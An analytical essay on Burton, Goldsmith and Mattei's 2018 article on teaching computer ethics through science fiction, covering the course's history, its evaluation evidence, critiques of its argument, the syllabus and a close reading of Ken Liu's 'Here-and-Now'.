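# "How to Teach Computer Ethics through Science Fiction" (Burton, Goldsmith and Mattei, 2018)

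## How the course and the article came about, 2011–2018

Emanuelle Burton, Judy Goldsmith and Nicholas Mattei published *How to Teach Computer Ethics through Science Fiction* in August 2018 in *Communications of the ACM*, the magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery. They describe a university course in which computing students learn ethics by reading and discussing short stories, and they argue that other teachers should try it. Goldsmith is a professor of computer science at the University of Kentucky. Mattei, who was then at IBM Research and later moved to Tulane University, works on artificial intelligence. Burton came to the subject from the humanities. She holds a doctorate in religion and literature and has written on ethics in the Narnia and Hunger Games books, according to *Computing and Technology Ethics* (2023), an AIhub interview with the authors. By 2018 she was teaching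 in the computer science department of the University of Illinois at Chicago.

Computing departments in the United States teach ethics partly because their accreditor, ABET (the Accreditation Board for Engineering and Technology), requires it. ABET's *Criteria for Accrediting Computing Programs, 2016-2017* required that every student have, by graduation, "an understanding of professional, ethical, legal, security and social issues and responsibilities". Burton, Goldsmith and Mattei call this a requirement for instruction in professional ethics, which is slightly too strong, since ABET specified what students must understand and let departments decide how to teach it. The more demanding *Criteria for Accrediting Computing Programs, 2026* require graduates to be able to make informed judgments based on legal and ethical principles. ABET still prescribes no particular course, so either a full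 semester or a few good lectures would presumably meet the requirement.

As Burton and colleagues describe the usual practice, professional ethics courses steered students toward values the profession had already agreed on, such as honesty. Codes of ethics, the written statements of members' duties that societies like the ACM publish, were standard material. Teachers who wanted something more concrete used case studies, short scenarios in which the dilemma is already identified. Many departments left ethics entirely to courses elsewhere in the university, because most computer scientists have no training in teaching it. Instructors who include ethics in a technical course often feel short of time or unequipped, according to *Science Fiction as an Entry Point for Ethical Frameworks*, a paper on engineering and computing education.

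### Book reviews in place of exams

The Kentucky experiment with fiction began as a way to get undergraduates to read research papers. Goldsmith used to open her Introduction to Artificial Intelligence, an elective for seniors, by asking the class for permission not to give exams. Goldsmith and Mattei (2011) report in *Science Fiction as an Introduction to AI Research* that about 2 percent of students wanted an exam anyway. The others could write a survey paper, implement an algorithm, give a talk or write a story, but by far the most popular choice was to review a novel or film in which AI matters to the plot.

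For the review, students had to find a technical question inside the story, read at least two peer-reviewed papers or advanced book chapters on it, and judge whether the fictional technology was feasible. One student began with the walking forklift in *Aliens* and read research on controlling machines that have more degrees of freedom than their controls. Another compared the iris scanners in *Minority Report* with the cameras available at the time and concluded that the hardware was the limiting factor.

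After the reviews became part of the course, students gave it higher ratings for stimulating them to read further. Semester averages were between 2.6 and 3.0 out of 4 in the four earlier offerings and between 3.6 and 4.0 in the three later ones. The difference is statistically significant, but the test compares only seven averages, and the 4.0 came from a class of eight. Goldsmith also had several more years of teaching experience by then. Goldsmith and Mattei acknowledge that student evaluations are not the most reliable measure, but they note that class size, workload and similar factors had stayed nearly constant.

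Goldsmith told students that discussion of social consequences was welcome but not required, and a few included it in their reviews of *Blade Runner* and *Moon*. She began to discourage papers on Isaac Asimov's *I, Robot* because she was disappointed that students retold his ethical puzzles without connecting them to modern scholarship. So a story full of moral problems did not, on its own, get students to analyze them, and the later ethics course taught the theory first.

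Goldsmith and Mattei reused one argument almost word for word. They wrote that computer science has a lot of consensus, so its teachers tend to hand down facts, and students graduate with little practice at questions that have more than one good answer. In 2011, their example was a working programmer choosing between two similar technologies. They published a longer account of the research assignment in 2014. By 2015, they had changed the passage to be about ethical decisions.

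Other teachers had already used science fiction to teach ethics. In spring 2009 the journal *Teaching Ethics* printed A. Pease's syllabus for a practical ethics course that engaged students from various majors, including computer science and engineering. Goldsmith and Mattei did not cite Pease in 2011, so the syllabus may not have inspired them. But in a 2015 workshop paper, *Teaching AI Ethics Using Science Fiction*, Burton, Goldsmith and Mattei quote Pease's observation that fiction often removes the "intellectual and emotional resistance" some students feel toward ethics at first, and they kept quoting it for years. The printed article of 2018 mistakenly credits the line to Alec Nevala-Lee, who had given a talk on the science fiction editor John W. Campbell. The reference number beside his name leads to Pease, and the authors' manuscript, *How to Teach Computer Ethics with Science Fiction*,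 also cites Pease, so the wrong name probably got in during editing. The article also has a quotation about the magazine *Amazing Stories* that does come from Nevala-Lee.

### The first class

Kentucky first offered "Science Fiction and Computer Ethics" in spring 2013, taught by Goldsmith. Twenty-nine students enrolled, and 22 filled in the evaluation form, which used a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 4 (strongly agree). Burton and colleagues report averages of 3.9 for the overall value of the course, 4.0 for the quality of the teaching, and 3.7 for whether students had learned to respect viewpoints different from their own. One student wanted the course to be compulsory because it spent more time on the consequences of programming than "the day or two" in the department's introductory class.

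These ratings are good evidence that the students enjoyed the course and thought well of their teacher, but poor evidence of what they learned. The 3.7 for respecting other viewpoints is the students' rating of themselves at the end of a course they liked. Burton and colleagues report no measurement from the start of the semester and no comparison with a conventional ethics class, and seven students did not reply. The students were also partly self-selected, because they saw a chance to get credit for reading and watching science fiction. It is also unclear how much the fiction contributed. Students gave the course 4.0 for encouraging participation, but the authors think this owed more to the discussion format than to the topic, so a small discussion class on ordinary case studies might have scored just as well.

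Burton, Goldsmith and Mattei say that all course evaluations should be taken with a grain of salt, but they conclude that the results imply they achieved their goal of getting students to think critically and engage with a plurality of views. Their caution is more justified than their conclusion. They add that they would want to see results from other instructors and institutions.

In 2015 they said they worried that people discussing AI ethics focused on future machines and neglected the surveillance and job losses already under way. They chose a broad range of material for their science fiction teaching. Charlie Chaplin's *Modern Times* (1936) proved popular, and the class could move easily from its assembly line to robotic factories and self-driving cars. Some colleagues wondered whether science fiction would put women off. Burton and colleagues had not found that it did, though they give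 no figures, and they advise including works in which at least two women talk to each other about something besides a man.

### One story and three theories

In *Using “The Machine Stops” for Teaching Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Burton, Goldsmith and Mattei showed what such a discussion could look like by applying three ethical theories to a single story. They introduce each theory with its basic question.

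Deontologists start from moral law and ask "what is my duty?" In Immanuel Kant's version, the best known, each person has to find the law by their own reason, and a true law holds for everybody. Kant considers it a failure to obey other people's rules without examining them. Virtue ethicists, following Aristotle, start from character and ask "who should I be?" They care about the habits and dispositions that let a person flourish in particular circumstances. Utilitarians, following Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill, ask "what is the greatest possible good for the greatest number?" In principle, they answer by adding up the gains and losses of everyone an action affects. "How to Teach Computer Ethics through Science Fiction" suggests that students tend to like utilitarianism best at first, perhaps because it looks the most like computation.

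In E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" (1909), people live underground, each alone in an identical room, where a world-spanning Machine supplies food, music, medicine and video calls. Vashti, who has about a thousand acquaintances and almost never leaves her armchair, is content. Her son Kuno has found a way up to the surface, and for this he faces expulsion into the open air, which would kill him. Some years later the Machine breaks down, and mother and son die together in the ruins. Burton and colleagues remark that it is hard to discuss the ethics of attention with students who are half absorbed in their phones. The story's age helps in class because Forster's world contains no game or app that anyone in the room is attached to.

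The Machine treats efficiency as the good. To a utilitarian it looks at first like a success, since it meets the most needs for the most people with the least waste. But people have to move across the world because a room is free there or because they are needed there for breeding, and their consent does not seem to matter. They lose little by moving, because all the cities are the same. The Machine does not provide the sort of experience Kuno wants. Burton and colleagues read the story as a fierce critique of utilitarian thinking, but they add that a utilitarian can blame the Machine's bad definition of "best" rather than the theory.

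A deontologist would look at the conflict of laws. Vashti lives by the Book of the Machine, under which the duties of parents "cease at the moment of birth". Kuno acts on a law he seems to find in himself. Burton and colleagues decide between the two by asking which is more universal. They argue that the Machine is supposed to cover the whole survivable world and does not, whereas touch and bodily experience are more truly universal. This is the weakest of the three readings, because Kant's test is whether a rule could hold for everyone who reasons, and an experience can be common to all human beings without passing or failing it. A student could probably build a better Kantian objection from the breeding transfers, by asking whether anybody could want a general rule that lets people be used in this way.

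The virtue ethics reading is the richest, perhaps partly because Burton's 2014 dissertation was about practical wisdom in the Narnia books. It helps explain a detail that the other two readings have trouble with. Kuno's explorations are technically legal, yet he admits they are not proper, not "mechanical". He has failed to be the sort of person the Machine's society admires. Vashti has lived up to that ideal for so long that sunlight and touch horrify her. Kuno has a different idea of what a human being should be, and he grows into it by practice. He walks up and down the railway platform outside his room until he is tired, and recovers a sense of near and far. As he gets stronger he explores further, and his new habits change his aims, until he imagines getting out altogether.

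The 2016 paper is a teaching guide and does not test whether students reason better after such a discussion. It records the only complaint about the course up to then, from a student who objected that nobody had provided the answers to the dilemmas. By 2018 the syllabus used Forster's story mainly to teach virtue ethics.

### Into ordinary AI courses

*Ethical Considerations in Artificial Intelligence Courses* (Burton, Koenig and colleagues, 2017), published in AI Magazine, offered departments a less demanding alternative to a semester of fiction. Burton, Goldsmith and Mattei wrote it with three other AI researchers, Sven Koenig, Benjamin Kuipers and Toby Walsh. They proposed one or more lectures within a general AI course, in which students would consider the ethical issues, learn the three theories and apply them to a case. If time was short, all of this could fit into one lecture, with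 a second case as homework. The single-lecture version is hard to reconcile with their own insistence that students meet each theory separately and on its own terms before combining them.

Two of their three sample cases are films. In *Robot & Frank*, a retired jewel thief with dementia gets a caretaker robot whose first priority is his health. The robot helps Frank plan a burglary because the planning keeps him active and mentally engaged. A deontologist would notice that the robot's duty to Frank overrides its duties to everyone else. A virtue ethicist would say the robot lacks phronesis, Aristotle's practical wisdom, because it looks after Frank's body at the expense of his moral well-being. A utilitarian can object to the thefts even if, as Frank says, only insurance companies suffer, because theft makes everybody spend more on guarding what they own. The second film is *Terminator 2*,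 in which a military AI starts a nuclear war after its makers try to switch it off.

The remaining case uses no fiction. It concerns machine learning systems that reproduce old discrimination, such as software that courts use to estimate whether a prisoner will reoffend. This is wrong under all three ethical theories, but for different reasons. The deontologist objects that the law falls unevenly on people who deserve equal treatment. In virtue ethics, the harm is that whole groups lose the chance to develop their abilities. The utilitarian counts what society loses when those people cannot contribute. The six authors therefore used science fiction as one source of cases among several, though they thought it often worked better than historical or current events.

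The 2017 article also added the idea that describing a situation in ethical terms matters as much as judging it, and that teachers should train students to do both. The 2015 and 2016 papers had introduced ethics as overwhelmingly normative, that is, concerned with how people ought to act, and mentioned description only as something that some scholars do. The new idea became the center of the 2018 article. In 2017 Burton and five co-authors also stated that a foundation in science fiction "achieves better student learning, retention, and understanding", but they offered no measurements and cited only their earlier papers and the popularity of the courses. In a remark that reflects its date, they wrote that the singularity, the hypothetical point at which machines overtake human intelligence, was likely to be a low-probability problem with extremely high stakes.

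By the time Burton and colleagues submitted their manuscript to Communications of the ACM, Goldsmith had taught the ethics course three times and Burton twice. The printed version gives the number of times the course had been offered as seven on its first page and "more than eight" a few pages later. By then, Burton, Goldsmith and Mattei were also writing a textbook for the course.

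## The argument of August 2018: why rules are not enough and what stories add

Burton, Goldsmith and Mattei begin by pointing out that ordinary computing work takes place in conditions people could barely have imagined ten years earlier. A teacher therefore cannot predict which ethical problems students will meet in their jobs. Burton and colleagues conclude that a course should teach students how to think about ethical problems and let them reach their own conclusions. Graduates should be able to notice a problem that nobody has pointed out, describe it precisely, and discuss it with colleagues who hold different values.

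This is a good reason not to rely on detailed rules about particular technologies, but a weaker reason to leave out general ones. In the "Dieselgate" scandal, Volkswagen installed software that cut a diesel car's emissions only while regulators were testing it. The trick was technically clever, but an old rule against cheating would have covered it. As McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) recount in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, the engineers had also seen the problem and raised objections with management, but did not go to the authorities.

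Burton and colleagues partly anticipate this. They imagine a student who scores 100 percent on an ethics exam and then ignores the consequences of their work, or notices them and gives in to professional pressure. In their view, a course succeeds only if students keep examining their own conduct when it is inconvenient. No end-of-semester evaluation can show whether a course has met this demanding standard.

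Burton, Goldsmith and Mattei base their refusal to hand down conclusions on a 1980 essay by the philosopher Daniel Callahan about the goals of teaching ethics. Callahan wrote that no teacher can "pretend to know what finally counts as good moral conduct", and that university students are at an age when they must start reaching their own conclusions. The essay was part of a project of the Hastings Center, a research institute for ethics. McCarthy (1982), who reviewed the resulting book, *Ethics Teaching and Higher Education*, reports that the project rejected every kind of indoctrination. But Callahan also wanted teachers to elicit a sense of obligation and personal responsibility, and to stimulate the moral imagination, a phrase that the 2018 article borrows without defining.

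### The anthropologists' objection

Burton and colleagues support their position with a much larger claim. They write that scholars in ethics and anthropology agree that nobody can formulate universal precepts without reinforcing, on some level, the kinds of social inequality the precepts should combat. Their main evidence is a text by the anthropologist Melville Herskovits about the United Nations' plan for a Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

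In the article, Herskovits seems to assert that the declaration reflects only the values of Western Europe and America. The words come from a question to the drafters in the American Anthropological Association's *Statement on Human Rights* (1947): how can a declaration apply to all human beings and not express those values alone? The statement is dated June 24, 1947, more than a year before the UN adopted the declaration, so Herskovits could not have been judging the finished text. Burton and colleagues quoted the words as a question in 2016, but the 2018 article turns them into an assertion with an ellipsis and a bracketed "is".

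Herskovits argued that people absorb their values from the culture they grow up in, and that nobody has found a scientific technique for ranking cultures. He added that Western powers had used their belief in their own superiority to justify exploiting millions of people. A declaration based on one culture's moral code would therefore exclude everyone who lives by another. The history is hard to dispute, but the fact that nobody can rank cultures doesn't mean that everybody should respect all of them, because respect for other cultures is itself a value that many societies have rejected. Herskovits ended by calling for "world-wide standards of freedom and justice", which sound a lot like universal precepts. He could only suggest that states that oppress their citizens or conquer weaker peoples might be restrained through their own underlying cultural values.

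The anthropologists later changed their position. In the American Anthropological Association's *Declaration on Anthropology and Human Rights* (1999), the members took the Universal Declaration as their baseline and added a principle that they believed had "universal relevance": people and groups have a right to realize their capacity for culture, as long as they do not diminish the same capacity in others. The association's *2020 Statement on Anthropology and Human Rights* calls human rights "inherent in human existence" and describes the 1999 position as radically different from the 1947 one. It also says that Herskovits wrote in a personal capacity, although the association's journal had printed his text under the name of the association's executive board.

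Some of the old criticism survives. In 1999 the association's members rejected the "abstract legal uniformity" of Western tradition, and in 2020 the association acknowledged that earlier attempts to write down human rights had been culture-bound. These statements give Burton and colleagues considerable support for the view that such lists reflect the people who write them, but they don't show agreement that universal principles always reinforce inequality.

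Philosophers agree even less. Kantians and utilitarians, whose theories take up much of the course, both believe that some principles hold for everybody. Martha Nussbaum, whom the article quotes on the value of fiction, has defended a list of basic capabilities that every society owes its members. The claim is also hard to hold consistently, because anyone who objects to a precept for reinforcing inequality is relying on a principle against inequality, and presumably means it to hold in every culture. Burton and colleagues need only the narrower claim that people have to interpret whatever rules they adopt.

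### Neutral teachers and responsible students

The article also contains a tension that matters more in class. Burton and colleagues say that they do not impose a value system, yet they want professionals to put ethical knowledge above laziness and self-interest to avoid causing great harm, which is already a commitment about how to live. *What's the Purpose of Ethics Education?*, an essay on applied ethics teaching, says that no ethics teacher is neutral, because it would make no sense to argue against exploiting child labor unless one thought it was wrong.

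McCarthy, a Catholic priest, raised a similar objection to Callahan. He argued that a course that hurries past the question of why anyone should be moral will teach ethical skills without giving students a reason to use them. Callcut (2006) raises a more practical worry in *The Value of Teaching Moral Skepticism*, arguing that introductory ethics classes can unintentionally create or confirm skepticism about morality. Even classes that criticize relativism to prevent this can leave some skepticism behind. An article in Inside Higher Ed similarly warns that a course full of systematic frameworks and critique can leave students with the demoralizing sense that no moral position is defensible. Burton and colleagues run this risk too, because they teach three rival theories and decline to choose among them.

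The two aims are probably compatible. A teacher can leave open whether a company should build a particular surveillance tool and still insist that students consider everyone it would affect, give reasons, and act on what they conclude. Burton and colleagues seem to want something close to this. But considering everyone and acting on one's conclusions are values, and the article would have been clearer if they had said that they teach them. Callahan, by contrast, openly listed responsibility as a goal.

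### Rules for robots and codes for programmers

Burton and colleagues give two reasons why people in computing cannot simply apply a set of ethical rules without further thought, even if everyone agrees on the wording. Conditions change, so a rule that works in one setting can go wrong in another. Two people can also accept the same sentence but understand it differently.

Their example is a law enforcement robot with a rule never to shoot a human. This simple rule may fail to protect life when shooting one person would save several others. The designers would then have to decide how the robot should calculate the risks, and which information it should use or ignore. They would also have to ask how having robots that sometimes shoot people would harm a society.

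In 2016, the same authors used this rule to make nearly the opposite point. They wrote that the rule-based approach "works when it comes to programming the robots against concrete actions", such as shooting humans. They thought the problem was that nobody can program the roboticist in the same way. By 2018 they had decided that the rule was inadequate for the robot too.

The earlier view has some merit. The example shows that a flat ban has a drawback, but a robot that weighs lives might have a worse one, because it can misjudge a situation or fall under the control of someone with bad intentions. A careful designer might consider all this and still choose the ban. The example therefore supports thinking about rules before adopting them, which is the minimum that Burton and colleagues ask for. It gives much less support to replacing rules with case-by-case judgment.

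They treat professional codes of ethics in the same way. Early in the course, students review the codes of the ACM and the IEEE, a large engineering society, and discuss what kind of ethical thinking each one encourages and whether it would affect their own decisions. Students disagree about how useful or relevant the codes are, but nearly all agree that a code alone is not enough to guide a professional through a hard problem. The instructors then tell them that every code has this weakness and that the remedy is to prepare professionals better, not to perfect the code. The students' agreement is weak evidence, since they may have been repeating what their teachers plainly believed.

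The ACM would not have disagreed. In the summer of 2018 it adopted its first new code since 1992, and its announcement included the remark that the code "has not been designed as an algorithm for solving ethical problems". The drafters had already described the code as a basis for ethical decisions in ACM (2017), a draft that shows the changes under discussion. Earlier wording included a warning that people may interpret the code's terms differently and that its principles may seem to conflict. The booklet edition, ACM (2018), has sections on case studies and on using the code. Burton and colleagues are therefore arguing mainly against a way of teaching codes, and the people who write codes reject it too.

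Codes have another use that the article leaves out. Scientific American's *Computer Programmers Get New Tech Ethics Code* quotes a young programmer who had read the new ACM code and now knew "what to tell my boss" the next time a certain kind of request came up. The programmer apparently already knew that something was wrong. The code provided backing for a refusal, which skill in ethical reasoning does not.

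In November 2018, three months after the article, McNamara and colleagues published an experiment on whether reading the ACM code changes what developers say they would do. They recruited 63 students from a third-year software engineering course and 105 professionals with at least five years of experience. All of them imagined starting as a lead developer at a fictional company. The researchers told 29 students and 49 professionals that the company's culture was based on the ACM code, and showed them a short version with a link to the full text. They told the other 34 students and 56 professionals only that the company had strong ethical standards.

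Each participant then read 11 short scenarios, most of them adapted from programmers' posts on an online forum, and chose between two actions or answered "unsure". Seeing the code made no statistically significant difference on any scenario, among either students or professionals. In some scenarios it could hardly have helped, because almost everyone chose the better action without it. For example, 32 of the 34 students who had not seen the code chose to stay late at the office rather than take company data home on a personal drive, as did 27 of the 29 who had seen it. There was much more room for improvement in a scenario modeled on Dieselgate, but 21 of the 49 professionals who had seen the code were willing to build the test-evading software, compared with 21 of the 56 who had not.

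The experiment measured intentions, not behavior. It offered only two courses of action, where a real developer might find a third, and it was small enough that it could have missed a modest effect. Earlier studies in other fields had mixed results, and several found fewer unethical choices where a code was present. Still, the result fits the view that a code does little on its own. Burton and colleagues believe that people trained in ethical reasoning get more out of a code, but the experiment did not test this because nobody in it received such training.

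Nineteen of the students mentioned that they recognized the Dieselgate case, and none of them would build the cheating software, a significant difference from the other students (p = .013). The experimenters did not control who knew about the scandal, so these students may already have been more careful people. But perhaps a remembered story can influence a decision when a list of principles does not. If so, the effect came from a news story, and teachers could get it from a historical case study as easily as from fiction.

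### Who gets counted

Burton and colleagues think that most public discussion of ethics is loosely utilitarian, often without the speakers realizing that there are alternatives. Students arrive with the same habit. They talk about the greatest good without saying what "good" means, so each can use their own definition. They also tend to consider the effects on too few people.

The article's example is a factory that might replace its workers with robots. Students may count the happiness of the owners, the shareholders and the customers who will pay less, but forget the workers and the people whose jobs depend on the workers' spending. They may also fail to ask first whether it is reasonable to treat human beings and machines as interchangeable.

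Leaving out the workers is a mistake by utilitarianism's own standards, and a more careful utilitarian would catch it. In 2016, Burton and colleagues blamed the theory itself, which they said permits and even invites people to consider problems in isolation from larger systems. In 2018 they aimed most of the criticism at the "popular version". That is fairer, but it weakens the case for bringing in other theories, because a student who forgets the workers when adding up happiness could just as easily forget them when listing duties. The question about interchangeability is better evidence for teaching several theories, since a Kantian is more likely to raise it. The complaint that students leave people out also assumes that everyone affected matters, which is another universal principle.

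### Describing before judging

Burton and colleagues added the idea of ethical description in 2017. In the 2018 article they call it descriptive ethics, which may confuse readers who know some philosophy. Philosophers normally use that term for the empirical study of moral beliefs, such as a survey of what people in different countries think about euthanasia. Burton and colleagues use it to mean using the concepts of an ethical theory to describe what is happening and what is at stake.

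In the factory case, a utilitarian would list the gains and losses, including those of the shopkeepers near the plant. A Kantian would describe how the owners treat people who have worked for them. A virtue ethicist might notice that the workers are losing the chance to practice a skill. A student who can give all three descriptions has more to consider before deciding, and can understand a colleague who objects for a different reason. One student wrote in a 2017 course evaluation that they used to have ideas about right and wrong but "couldn't necessarily articulate why", and that the course had given them the tools to do so.

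An example from medical ethics shows how a new description of a problem can help people understand it. In defending ethics classes that do not supply answers, the Prindle Institute (2026) points to Judith Jarvis Thomson's argument about abortion. Thomson showed that even if a fetus has a right to life, that right alone does not determine what other people are morally required to do for it. Someone who rejects her conclusion can still understand more clearly what the disagreement is about.

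However, description and judgment are hard to separate. Saying that the owners are treating their workers like worn-out equipment both describes the layoffs and condemns them. Burton and colleagues admit that the boundary is sometimes fuzzy, because which details seem important depends on the theory one adopts. Describing first can slow students down and show them more of the situation, but it does not give them a neutral set of facts to judge afterwards.

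### What a story can do

"How to Teach Computer Ethics through Science Fiction" draws on Nussbaum's *Love's Knowledge* (1990) to explain what fiction adds. Nussbaum argues that reading is like life in that we care about the characters and share their uncertainty, but unlike it in that the story is not ours, so our own jealousies and angers do not distort our view. Burton and colleagues think this combination lets students see how ethical problems are entangled with the rest of a person's life, while keeping enough distance to think about principles.

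Burton, Goldsmith and Mattei argue that science fiction suits computing students especially well. Its settings are closer to the futures students will work in than the settings of realistic novels are, and an unfamiliar world makes readers less likely to defend the opinions they already hold. Some stories also imagine research that does not depend on today's companies, universities and funders, which may help students see that technology could develop differently.

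Involvement and distance may not always increase together. A very strange world might keep a student's politics out of the discussion but also make the characters harder to care about. Lowering readers' defenses is also risky, because if a story can make them more open to a good argument they would normally resist, it can presumably do the same for a bad one.

The comparison with case studies is central to the argument. A case study usually identifies the dilemma for students, and Burton and colleagues object that this gives them no practice at finding the problem themselves, as they will have to do at work. In *Experience Report*, Burton, Goldsmith and colleagues (2026) restate the argument with three other computing teachers and give case studies more credit. They say that case studies give a class a shared set of facts, and that a good one can convey some of the mess in which real problems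 appear. But they believe a good story can do everything important that a case study does, often better.

Their reason is that people in stories have goals, friends and unrelated troubles, and they meet the ethical problem in the middle of a project, as people do in life. They also have personalities that shape what they notice, whereas the people in a case study are usually featureless. The 2026 authors quote the philosopher Bernard Williams, who argued that philosophers should not simply take their examples from life, because what they offer in place of literature "will not be life, but bad literature".

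Williams's remark is convincing against the invented half-page dilemma but less so against a detailed historical case, which the 2026 definition of case studies also covers. A class that worked through the record of the Volkswagen affair would also have to find the moment when an engineering problem became an ethical one. It would have one advantage over a class reading fiction, because the consequences really happened, whereas in a story the author decides what follows from each choice.

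Stories also frame problems, as Burton and colleagues' own reading of Forster shows. They call "The Machine Stops" a fierce critique of utilitarian thinking and say that Forster invites the reader to reject the Machine. He introduces Vashti as a "swaddled lump of flesh" before she has done anything, makes her son the one who longs for touch and open air, and then has the whole system collapse. They also describe the story as "a case study for ethical analysis". Forster never labels the dilemma, so students have to put it into words themselves, which is an advantage over the usual classroom case. But he steers their sympathies, and that may be harder to notice than a problem stated in the first line. A teacher could draw attention to this by asking how Vashti would have told the story, or whether the Machine would still be wrong if it had never broken down.

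## The course the article describes, with one story worked through

Students in "Science Fiction and Computer Ethics" first learn to use ethical theories and then apply them to particular technologies. They begin with a quick overview of the theories and a discussion of the ACM and IEEE codes. They then spend two class days each on utilitarianism, deontology and virtue ethics. On the first day they discuss a critical reading that introduces the theory. On the second they discuss a short story, which they have already described in writing in that theory's terms. The rest of the semester covers topics such as privacy, care robots, news and social media, self-driving cars and warfare.

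Burton and colleagues print part of their spring 2017 syllabus in the manuscript of the article. They leave out several weeks.

| Week | Topic | Story | Other reading | Writing due |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Using ethical language to describe | Isaac Asimov, "The Dead Past" | | |
| 2 | Professional ethics | | ACM and IEEE codes | |
| 3 | Utilitarianism | Harlan Ellison, "'Repent, Harlequin!' Said the Ticktockman" | | Description 1 |
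| 4 | Deontology | Elizabeth Bear, "Dolly" | | Description 2 |
| 4 or 5 | Virtue ethics | E. M. Forster, "The Machine Stops" | | Description 3 |
| 6 | Selfhood and technological mediation | James Patrick Kelly, "Itsy Bitsy Spider" | "Robot carers, ethics, and older people" | Description 4 |
| 9 | Privacy | Ken Liu, "Here-and-Now" | "Privacy as Contextual Integrity"; "A case against online privacy"; "Privacy, speech, and values" | |
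| 14 | Ethical warfare | Linda Nagata, "Codename: Delphi" | "Ethical robots in warfare"; "The problem of dirty hands"; "War goes viral" | Argument 3 |
| Last | Integrity at work; conclusion | E. Saxey, "Not Smart, Not Clever"; "The Dead Past" again | | Argument 4 |

The manuscript lists both deontology and virtue ethics under week 4, probably because the label for week 5 is missing. In her syllabus for the following spring, *Science Fiction and Computer Ethics*, Goldsmith (2018) gave each theory its own week and started with deontology. She also scheduled weeks on eldercare, attention, and power and scarcity, which a teacher could use to fill the gaps in the table. Her class met twice a week for 75 minutes. Students didn't need to know how to program, but they had to be able to read and write English and to think and write analytically.

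The written work moves from description to argument over the semester. Goldsmith's students also held class debates and did a midterm and a final project, each with a proposal due several weeks before.

### What the stories are for

Asimov's "The Dead Past" opens and closes the course. In the story, the government restricts a machine for viewing the past. Researchers who build their own version learn too late that the past includes the previous second, so anyone can now spy on anyone. Students first read the story to practice describing a situation in ethical language. In the final week they reread it under the heading "What can you do? What should you do?" A teacher could collect a written description each time and compare the two, but Burton and colleagues don't mention doing this.

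Burton, Goldsmith and Mattei use the story "Dolly" to teach deontology. Dolly, a sex robot, has killed her owner, and a detective and a software expert have to find out why. Someone may have planted a malicious program that caused the killing and then erased itself. If Dolly is only a tool, all the duties in the case belong to human beings. If she can reason and choose, a Kantian also has to consider what her owner owed her and whether she had a duty not to kill him. Students kept coming back to this story and to "The Machine Stops" when they discussed later topics.

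Two stories concern robots that look after parents with dementia. In "Itsy Bitsy Spider", a woman visits her estranged father and finds him living with a robot made to look like her as a child. The android that narrates "Today I Am Paul" impersonates the relatives its patient wants to see. Burton and colleagues use both stories to discuss care robots, and then, more broadly, how a technical solution changes relationships between people. For example, a daughter might visit less often if a convincing copy of her is always there, and her father might not notice.

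The article attributes "Today I Am Paul" to "Paul Shoemaker", but the author is Martin L. Shoemaker. Kimminau (2015) confirms this in *Clarkesworld #107, August 2015*, a review of the magazine issue in which the story appeared, and so does Baen's publisher page for *Today I Am Carey*, the novel that grew out of it. The mistake presumably comes from the title character's name. The manuscript makes the same mistake in its text but lists "Shoemaker, M. L." in its references. The printed article omits that reference, so its readers can't check the name against it.

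Paolo Bacigalupi's "The Gambler" is about a reporter from Laos whose serious stories attract far fewer readers than his colleagues' celebrity gossip. Burton and colleagues use it to discuss the attention economy, in which publishers compete for clicks and minority voices have extra difficulty being heard. In Michael Burstein's "Teleabsence", a poor boy gets into a virtual school by posing as another pupil. They use it to show how a technology meant to reduce inequality can make it worse, and to ask how far people can reinvent themselves online.

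### Questions for students and details for the teacher

Burton and colleagues wrote two kinds of supporting material. Students receive a story frame, which is a short introduction with study questions. The teacher receives a pedagogy guide, which points out themes and details that can complicate the discussion.

The frame is meant to direct students' attention to certain issues without telling them how to answer ethical questions, or even how to ask them. Burton and colleagues expect students' first attempts to be inadequate but consider them essential practice.

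Their frame for "Here-and-Now" gives students more help than this suggests. They begin it by saying that Aaron, the main character, has to confront the question of how much information is worth. One of the study questions also lists the people students might think about, including strangers who appear only as the subjects of somebody's request. Burton and colleagues worried that students would forget people like these in the factory example, but here the list includes them. However, the frame does not mention Aaron's most important decision, which students still have to find themselves.

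Burton and colleagues say that a bare list of the guide's details, which are not answers, would not help students much. They advise teachers to lead a Socratic discussion, in which students work things out in response to questions, and to bring in a detail when the class has settled on an explanation that ignores it. For example, Aaron taught his mother to use the app, so if students decide that he is simply a victim of other people's curiosity, the teacher could ask who taught her to use it.

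Students will probably want to discuss the app immediately. Burton and colleagues recommend spending at least 20 to 30 minutes on Aaron's experiences first, which is more than a quarter of a 75-minute class. They think this makes the discussion more focused. It probably also delays the general opinions about privacy that students would have held without reading the story.

The later textbook has a pedagogy guide for each of its twelve stories, with more of this advice in a fixed format. A section called "It's not that simple" covers passages that readers often think have only one meaning. A "Distraction warning" lists topics that tend to lead discussion off course and suggests ways to bring it back. The guide's introduction warns teachers against extracting a story's ideas and ignoring the details around them. This is slightly at odds with the distraction warnings, because a teacher who steers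 the class away from a distraction is deciding which details matter. Even an open-ended discussion therefore depends on the teacher's judgment of what is worth discussing.

### The plot of "Here-and-Now"

Liu published the story in the online magazine Kasma SF on November 1, 2013, according to Liu's bibliography, *Short Fiction*. It works well as a sample partly because it is free to read. The 2023 textbook reprints it, according to Author Wars' bibliographic listing, *Here-and-Now*.

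The story takes place over one afternoon and evening. Aaron uses an app called Tilly Here-and-Now, where people anonymously request information of any kind and offer a payment, or "bounty", to whoever supplies it. Burton and colleagues compare it to a mixture of TaskRabbit, where people hire others for errands, Pokémon Go, a phone game that sends players to real places, and Yik Yak, an anonymous local message board. Liu took the idea for the app from a 2013 research paper by Christian von der Weth and Manfred Hauswirth, but added the payments. One of the study questions is how calling them bounties instead of fees affects the way people think about the exchange.

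Aaron likes collecting bounties and guessing why anyone would want the information. He believes the app makes him more aware of the world and more connected to his community. He is much less willing to share information about himself. He hides his part in the school play from his mother and won't tell his acquaintance Lucas how much he has earned.

Lucas has bought a video of two girls kissing. Aaron thinks it invades their privacy, but Lucas would have enjoyed it more if he had known them, and plans to offer a higher bounty next time and limit the area. "It's amazing what you can get just by asking," he says. (The printed article presents this line as the story's first sentence, perhaps because it stands at the top of the story frame in the manuscript.)

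Then a request comes in about a car's license plate. Lucas sees an ordinary way to make money, but Aaron recognizes his father's car. He works out that his mother posted the request because she suspects his father is having an affair. Aaron posts a decoy request to keep Lucas from fulfilling hers. At dinner his parents behave as if nothing has happened, and their voices sound the same to him. His mother has also learned about the play, because another user answered a different request of hers.

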